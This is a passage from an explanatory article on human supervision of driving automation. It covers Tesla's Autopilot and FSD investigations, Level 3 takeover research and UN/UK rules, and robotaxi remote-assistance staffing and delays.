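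Cameras can also fail when the driver turns sharply, the light is poor or a hand covers the face. Head direction is only a rough guide to where the eyes are pointing, and the Sydney system did not measure drowsiness, which other systems infer from blinking and eyelid movement. No camera can show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it. Checking which objects the driver faced is a sensible response, but the check covers only objects the car has detected, so a driver who faced all of those but not a pedestrian the car had missed would still get a perfect score.

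Cars on sale mostly use a simpler method, a timer that runs while the driver's eyes are off the road or hands are off the wheel and resets when they return. At a set limit the car shows a message. If the driver ignores it, the car adds a sound, and then perhaps a vibration or a jab of the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, many cars switch on their hazard lights and slow to a stop, often in their lane. A driver who ignores too many warnings may also lose access to the system for the rest of the trip or longer, which engineers call a lockout.

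Setting the limit involves the same trade-off as setting any other alarm. A short limit annoys drivers who are checking a mirror, while a long one can let the car reach a hazard before the alarm sounds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds.

### Rules and ratings

The main international rule, UN Regulation 171, covers Level 2 systems. It came into force in September 2024 and applies in Europe and several other markets. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and come to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. It must also lock the driver out of the system after repeated inattention. The regulation forbids carmakers to mislead customers about what a system can do. The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later amendments allow hands-off driving on motorways, where the car must rely mainly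 on a camera to monitor the driver.

The United States has no equivalent federal standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA works mainly through defect investigations and recalls, after the cars are on the road.

Independent testers rate the safeguards separately from how well the car drives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published its first such ratings in March 2024. It wanted systems to monitor both gaze and hands, to escalate quickly through several kinds of alert, and to slow the car if the driver still did not respond. None of the 14 systems was rated good. One, from Lexus, was rated acceptable, two were marginal, and 11 were poor, including both of Tesla's.

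In 2020, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gave each car the lower of its scores for assistance and for keeping the driver engaged. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so it got 36. This seems the right way to score a supervised system, because better steering does not make up for a driver who has stopped looking.

### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

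The largest public test of driver monitoring has come from two Level 2 systems that Tesla put on US roads. Autopilot, which Tesla stopped offering on new cars in the US in January 2026, steers within a lane and controls speed. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on August 13, 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people.

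For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten seconds, and less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though the drivers had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria.

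Crash records can't show how often supervision worked, because they leave out cases such as a driver braking in time for a parked fire engine. NHTSA gave no comparable figures for people driving without Autopilot, who also hit things in plain view. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that drivers could satisfy the monitoring system right up until they crashed.

In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed. This design is awkward to combine with torque sensing, because the driver must apply some force to the wheel, but too much switches the automatic steering off.

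NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot combined permissive limits on where and how it could operate with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. Fridman had recommended the opposite, a car that is exceptional at sensing the driver but only good at driving.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had on US roads. The recall's software update added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or near traffic signals. It also provided for "eventual suspension" of drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to recall wording quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati.

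Four months later, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when the agency's testers obscured the cabin camera, the warnings began at the same point after the update as before it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention.

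### Full Self-Driving and the missing warnings

With FSD, NHTSA has asked more about what the car tells the driver. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla built a detector that is supposed to recognise when their view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, an update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

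These are silent failures like those described in the previous section. They also weaken the argument that people and machines fail differently, because low sun and fog can blind a driver and a camera at the same time.

One question in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether the company tested its effect on drivers. Making an alert quieter reduces the irritation of false alarms but also makes drivers more likely to miss real ones.

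NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. When a user asked whether it was now possible to text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso, reclining the seat until the wheel was out of reach, and talking about taking a nap. Such statements work as a system-provided prior, since a driver who believes them starts the trip expecting that a hazard is unlikely. An on-screen warning then has to overcome that expectation.

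NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked NHTSA whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards against covered cameras, sunglasses and hats. The videos do not show how common the problem is, but if they are genuine, the monitoring did not prevent even sleep, the most extreme form of inattention. NHTSA has a separate investigation of FSD, opened in October 2025, into more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

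### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Musk and other Tesla executives say FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by Reuters objected to the comparison. For cars using FSD, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but it compared them with a national crash rate that includes much milder accidents.

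NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If an analyst counts only airbag crashes for one group of cars and every police-reported crash for an equally safe group, the first group will look 5.6 times safer. A tenfold advantage calculated this way would really be an advantage of 1.8. The 1.8 is only an illustration, because Tesla's national rate may not match this definition exactly.

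Other differences make the system look safer than it is. The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and may well leave it off in the hardest conditions. Tesla also does not learn of every crash, because its data come largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and a damaged antenna or a poor phone signal can prevent a report.

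Tesla's figures rightly cover the car and driver together, because the product requires a driver. A mistake that the driver corrected in time therefore does not count against the system. But the comparison should then be with similar people driving equally new cars on the same roads without FSD, and the tenfold figure is not based on that comparison. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said in April 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to a Claims Journal headline.

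Death counts alone do not settle whether a person should watch all the time. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson reported further cases from partly redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Such totals do not give a crash rate without the miles driven, and a report that a system was in use does not establish that it caused the crash. In one fatal case, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

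### The European decision

Reuters found that Tesla also presented the disputed figures to European regulators. The Netherlands approved FSD first, and seven other countries had followed by early October, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Approval across the European Union requires support from 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27.

In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, objects that the decision would bring hands-off driving to city streets and rural roads on the basis of a single national approval. Supervising a car is harder there than on a motorway, because pedestrians and crossing traffic leave less time to notice a mistake. Germany's transport minister, however, supports quick approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs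 EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

Tesla has made some concessions. In November the Dutch authority approved its request to cut the amount by which the software may exceed speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Italy's endorsement that month brought the number of supportive countries to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*).

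The member states may vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The system they are considering is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. In 2024 NHTSA complained that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the car too much, and pointed out that rival companies preferred words like "assist".

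## The view that a person should take over only when called

The driver of a Level 2 car must watch it throughout, and spends hours waiting for mistakes that it gives no sign of making. Supporters of conditional automation (Level 3) regard most of that effort as wasted. They argue that if a car can recognise its own limits, it should let the person read or watch a film and call them back with enough warning. Companies that have built Level 3 cars, including Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda, take this view. The international and British rules for such cars also reflect this view, and use the term "transition demand" for the takeover request.

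### The argument for calling the driver

Responding to a takeover request is easier than keeping watch. A watching driver has to notice a small clue, such as a gap in a line of cones, and decide whether it justifies braking when nearly every earlier moment has been safe. After a takeover request, the driver can be almost certain that the car needs help and only has to work out what to do. Relying on requests can also be fairer, because drivers need not be legally to blame for driving that the law allowed them to ignore.

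Suppose a Level 3 car recognises a share q of the situations it cannot handle, and a share s of its requests end safely, either because the driver takes over well or because the car stops. Car and driver together then get through q × s of those situations. If a watching Level 2 driver corrects a share c of the same car's mistakes, calling the driver is at least as safe when

q × s ≥ c

If q is 99% and s is 98%, a watching driver would have to correct 97 of every 100 mistakes to do as well as one who takes over only when called. The Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed give some reason to doubt that drivers can sustain that rate for long.

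The weakness of this view is that it relies on the car to detect when it needs help. A car that does not recognise a construction zone cannot call the driver to deal with it. A Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road, may still catch a mistake the car has missed, but a Level 3 driver reading a book almost certainly won't.

### A takeover, second by second

A takeover starts when the car detects a limit to what it can handle. Its map can show some limits, such as the end of a motorway, several minutes ahead. Its sensors detect others, such as a crashed vehicle or worn lane markings, only when they come into range. The car then issues a takeover request. The driver looks up, takes the wheel, works out what is happening, brakes or steers, and steadies the car.

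Gold, Damböck and colleagues timed these stages in a driving simulator in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013). They told 32 BMW employees that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. While the car drove at 120 km/h (75 mph), the employees did a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7.

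The table gives approximate averages, some of them from Lu's thesis, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (2020).

| Time after the request | What the driver does | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Looks away from the task | 17 m |
| 1.5 s | Puts hands on the wheel | 50 m |
| 2.1 s (5-second group) | Brakes or steers deliberately | 70 m |
| 2.9 s (7-second group) | Brakes or steers deliberately | 96 m |
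| About 3 s | First looks in a side mirror | 100 m |

On average, drivers first checked a mirror when they were about to brake or steer, or had already begun to. At that point, the 5-second group had 2.9 seconds left before the wreck and the 7-second group had 4.1. The two extra seconds therefore gave drivers about 0.8 seconds more to decide and 1.2 seconds more to act.

The time budget, the time between the request and the moment when the car can no longer cope, depends on how far ahead the car can recognise a problem and how fast it is driving. At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in 5 seconds, 233 metres in 7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds. If its sensors can recognise a blocked lane from 250 metres, the driver gets at most 7.5 seconds. To give the driver more time, a designer must fit better sensors, use information from maps or other vehicles, or make the car drive more slowly.

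### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles the largest collection of takeover times, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation in takeover times comes from differences between the experiments. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when a study gave them a large time budget instead of a small one. People with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver was being careful. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task on a mounted screen added only 0.29 seconds. In a few comparisons, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the alert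 included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Age made no consistent difference.

Drivers also responded one second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go months without a request to take over, so the slower first response is probably the better guide to real use.

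Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies. But the drivers were safety drivers in test cars who were already watching the road, so that average is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

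Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on how much time a car should give the driver to respond. The recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, taking over took 2.65 seconds, which left 6.00 seconds of the recommended budget for the manoeuvre itself. These recommendations are weaker evidence than they look, because in eight of the eleven studies the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried.

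The review concludes that no fixed budget suits everyone and proposes an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from where the driver's eyes and hands are, so it would call a driver who is holding a tablet sooner. It would add a buffer to the predicted time so that the driver can complete the manoeuvre. If the car calls very early, a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may treat the request as a false alarm. The idea is sensible for limits that the car knows about well in advance. But when a wreck comes into view at 250 metres and the driver needs 12 seconds, there isn't enough time, and the car has to slow down.

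### Why the average misleads

Crashes happen to the drivers who are slowest to take over, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they need. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in much less than a second but some people take ten. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites an earlier review's warning that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

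Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 47 would take more than 7 seconds to start braking or steering. If the standard deviation were half as large, with the same average, only about one driver in 5,400 would take that long. If drivers had 7 seconds to respond, those in the first case would run out of time more than a hundred times as often as those in the second, but comparing the averages would show no difference.

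A driver who starts to steer 6.9 seconds into a 7-second budget is also too late. One study in Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. If a designer added those 4 seconds to the average takeover time of 3 seconds and set a 7-second budget, about 40% of drivers would have less than 4 seconds left, assuming the wider of the two curves. A 10-second budget would reduce that to about 4%, which is still far too many if the driver is the only protection.

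The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers excluded participants who never reacted from the mean. They found that times varied more in studies with longer averages, so the mean does give some information about the slowest reactions. But they say their analysis cannot establish which time budget is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

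### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Gold and colleagues compared their drivers with a second group who drove the same road themselves and came upon the same accident without an alarm. The drivers called back from the tablet braked or swerved much harder. With 5 seconds, their peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 for those already driving. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8, so the called drivers handled the car more roughly with 7 seconds than the manual drivers did with 5.

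Most of the called drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulated lane beside them was empty, but the researchers thought a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups. The 5-second group reacted sooner and would have seemed better on reaction time alone, but three people in it stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The experiment was small, with 28 called drivers and 13 manual drivers left in the analysis.

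Drivers can grip the wheel well before they regain situation awareness, which is knowing what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In one experiment in Lu's thesis, 34 people watched 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane motorway. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Longer clips improved their count of the cars up to about 7 seconds and their placement of the cars up to about 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

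Real drivers could need more time than this, because the participants were already looking at the screen and had no car to control. They could also need less, because a driver can brake for a wreck without knowing the speed of every car behind. A second experiment tested decisions directly. Thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a car stopping in their lane, and chose whether to brake, move left, move right or do nothing. Even after 9 seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75% of the dangerous scenes.

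Steadying the car takes even longer. Lu cites simulator research suggesting that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to control a vehicle as smoothly as before. A driver who seems to have taken over after 3 seconds can therefore spend another 15 seconds or more at motorway speed with only a partial picture of the traffic. Some systems are designed to shorten this period by telling drivers to watch the road before they need to take over, or by giving a reason with the request.

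### What UN Regulation 157 and British law require

UN Regulation 157 has set the international requirements for Level 3 motorway driving since January 2021. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movements. When the car reaches a limit, it asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") and keeps driving. It must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².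 After a severe fault, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once.

For a limit known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the limit even if nobody responds. The distance needed for the 10-second wait and the stop rises steeply with speed.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
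| 120 km/h (75 mph) | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m |
| 130 km/h (81 mph) | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car's own sensors might cover the whole distance at 60 km/h, but at 130 km/h the car needs a map or a report from further up the road. British officials have questioned whether drivers can resume control safely within 10 seconds, and Lu's results suggest that many would take over before they fully understood the traffic around them. The regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds, but it offers less protection when a driver takes the wheel after 3 seconds and steers into an occupied lane.

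Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". To be authorised, a car that relies on transition demands, which tell this person to take over, must give them long enough to prepare, drive safely and legally in the meantime, and deal safely with any failure to respond. Until the transition period ends, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The immunity then ends even if the person has not touched the wheel. The user-in-charge remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

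Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims do not have to wait for a court to decide whether the request to take over came too late or the driver responded too slowly. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

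### Hazards that leave no time for a request

The main objection to this view is that many emergencies develop faster than anyone can respond to a call to take over. A car may cut in, or a load may fall from a lorry, leaving only a second or two to react. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took about 1.5 seconds just to reach the wheel.

Supporters reply that the car must deal with such hazards itself, and Regulation 157 requires this. If gentler braking could not prevent a collision, the car must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. The original text even gives a formula for vehicles that cut in. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time left before impact is more than

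v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for delay. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.04 seconds. No driver looking at a film could do anything useful in that time.

This is a good reply, but it takes most of the emergency work away from the person. In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers given 5 seconds' warning received the request 167 metres from the wreck. A car braking at only 4 m/s² from 120 km/h stops in 139 metres, so it could have stopped in its lane without help. In emergencies like this one, the driver mainly helps by keeping the car from stopping in a live motorway lane, where the traffic behind may hit it. The reply also works only for hazards that the car detects. If the car doesn't recognise the wreck, it will neither brake nor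 call the driver, who will still be reading.

### The Level 3 cars on sale

A car that must handle every sudden hazard, and stop safely when its driver does not respond, is expensive to build, and buyers have so far received fairly little in return. Its steering, brakes and power supply all need backups, because nobody is ready to step in if one of them fails.

Mercedes-Benz sold the first Level 3 system in the United States, Drive Pilot, on its S-Class and EQS saloons from late 2023. According to WardsAuto, it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to about 40 mph. In Germany the limit had reached 95 km/h (59 mph), Carscoops reported. Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the revised 2026 S-Class. The company told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the state-by-state approval process and the system's value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving,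 for now* also mentions rising costs and changes among suppliers. Neither article lists poor takeovers by drivers as a reason, so the withdrawal tells us more about the business case than about safety.

Drive Pilot had been the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes now offers Americans Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, and one for hands-free motorway driving is due in spring 2027, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. It still plans a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. General Motors plans to introduce its own eyes-off system on the electric 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and has given no date for its other models, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st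 to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

Other carmakers have been cautious about Level 3 or have abandoned it. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and BMW introduced a Level 3 option on its 7 Series in Germany in 2024. Audi developed a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon in 2017 but has since abandoned the idea, and it launched a hands-free Level 2 system in 2026, as Carscoops reported in *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026).

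China is now pushing hardest for Level 3. Its industry ministry approved the country's first two models in December 2025, and one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, began trials the next month on set routes, including a Beijing airport expressway. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that the trial fleet had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October. Even with no failures over that distance, the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about one per 50,000 kilometres.

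The final text of China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars became public in September (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Guangdong province is urging manufacturers to apply for Level 3 approval (Gasgoo, *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots*, 2026). Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars to Chinese customers in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026).

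## The view that the vehicle should drive itself and ask a remote person for advice

A Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat who can take over within seconds. Waymo, Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, have eliminated that role. They want the vehicle to handle every emergency itself and to ask people in a control centre only about ambiguous scenes.

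### The argument for asking

A person in a distant office can rarely react in time to prevent a collision. The typical delay between a Waymo car and the company's American control centres is 150 milliseconds each way. At 65 mph, the car covers about 29 feet while a picture travels to the office and a command travels back, and the person also needs time to understand the picture and respond. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, drivers who were already sitting in the car took between two and three seconds on average to brake or steer after an alarm.

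The companies therefore try to build vehicles that stay safe even if nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says this is a safety requirement for Aurora's trucks. A truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Answering a request is easier than keeping watch, just as it is at Level 3. The car can also reject a bad answer, and one remote assistant can serve many cars.

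Developers can learn from the requests too. Motional, another robotaxi company, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the drop to its cars getting better at avoiding these obstacles. The figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

This approach has the same weakness as Level 3 automation, because the car must recognise when it needs help. Waymo says its cars ask about ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, which should catch more mistakes.

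### A request from start to finish

Aurora was one of seven companies that wrote to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, in February and March 2026 about their remote staff. The letters describe how a request for advice works.

If a Motional robotaxi finds unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops, asks for help, and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan. A Waymo car stays in control and keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a reply.

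The request then joins a queue. Waymo's software matches it with a free remote assistant (Waymo calls them "agents") who has passed a test on that type of question. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are, and can call in more of them or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

The remote agent sees what the car's sensors show and, at Zoox, what the car intends to do. At Motional, the agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. An agent who is shown the car's plan starts from the car's interpretation of the scene. Waymo judges its agents on how long they take as well as whether they are correct, which might discourage them from taking a second look.

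Finally, the car checks the advice against its surroundings and follows, delays or refuses it. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to the pool. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves its car stopped and may send someone to it.

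### Remote driving and lost connections

Delay matters far more when a remote person drives the car directly than when they only advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Tesla allows remote driving of its robotaxis as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph, a car travels a little over 4 feet during a 300-millisecond delay, so remote driving is far more manageable than it would be on a freeway.

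Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. Its specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February Waymo had used the tool only in training.

A lost connection can be worse than a slow one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that calls for help because its software cannot drive through roadworks. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote person can no longer stop the car safely. The software may not be able to either, because the car is already outside the software's operational design domain.

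In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on a city street could be unsafe because of the vehicle behind. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. This seems a sensible rule for remote advice too, since some remote assistants, such as May Mobility's, can approve plans that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

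### What the companies told Senator Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | One-way delay | Where the remote staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Nevada |
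| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California |

Markey's main complaint is that all seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. May Mobility replied that companies measure this differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material, because its cars resolve most of them without human help.

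Waymo's objection to the raw number of requests is reasonable, because a car that asks a question and then resolves it itself has not relied on anyone. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude the requests the company considers unimportant.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides more than 400,000 rides and drives more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, so the cars must do nearly all the driving themselves. But this is still about 10 seconds of agent time per mile, enough for a brief question every mile or two, so the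 staffing figures don't show that requests are rare.

Cars run by Cruise, a now-defunct robotaxi company, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to news reports cited in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024).

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where the delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay even though they are over 1,000 miles apart. An extra tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds, as long as the car drives safely in the meantime. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

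The criticism of the agents' qualifications is stronger. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and Markey argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should generally have passed an American test. Waymo says it trains these agents in local US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States.

All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard probably works best against hazards the car can detect, such as a cyclist in its path. It is weaker when the car requests advice because it can't determine which rule applies, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in January 2026 after an agent gave it incorrect information.

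### How many vehicles one person can support

A company that employs one agent per car saves little on drivers, while one that employs too few leaves cars waiting. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the share of requests that find nobody free:

P = (aᵏ / k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

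Here k is the number of agents, and a is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the average time each takes. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and cannot wait.

Suppose that each of 300 cars asks for help twice an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes five hours of work every hour, so a is 5. With five agents, no agent would be free for 28% of requests, because requests come in clusters. With eleven agents, or about 27 cars per agent, that would fall to 0.8%.

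A fleet ten times as large would need 64 agents for the same level of service, or about 47 cars per agent, because busy and quiet periods even out in a larger pool. Waymo has about 43 cars per agent on duty, although some of its cars will be parked at any moment and some agents specialise in emergencies. The example's request rate is invented, so the similar ratios don't establish Waymo's actual request rate.

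The margin is small, however. If every car in the larger fleet requested advice four times an hour, 38% of requests would arrive when all 64 agents were busy. A car that needs only advice can usually wait, so a lack of free agents matters less than the formula implies, provided the car is waiting somewhere safe.

The two studies, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consider a harder job, in which remote supervisors take control of cars merging onto a freeway. A car needs a supervisor if both it and a vehicle on the freeway could reach the merge point within a few seconds, so it cannot wait. In the 2021 study, Hickert and colleagues calculated that cars that make room for each other could need fewer supervisors per car as such cars became more common.

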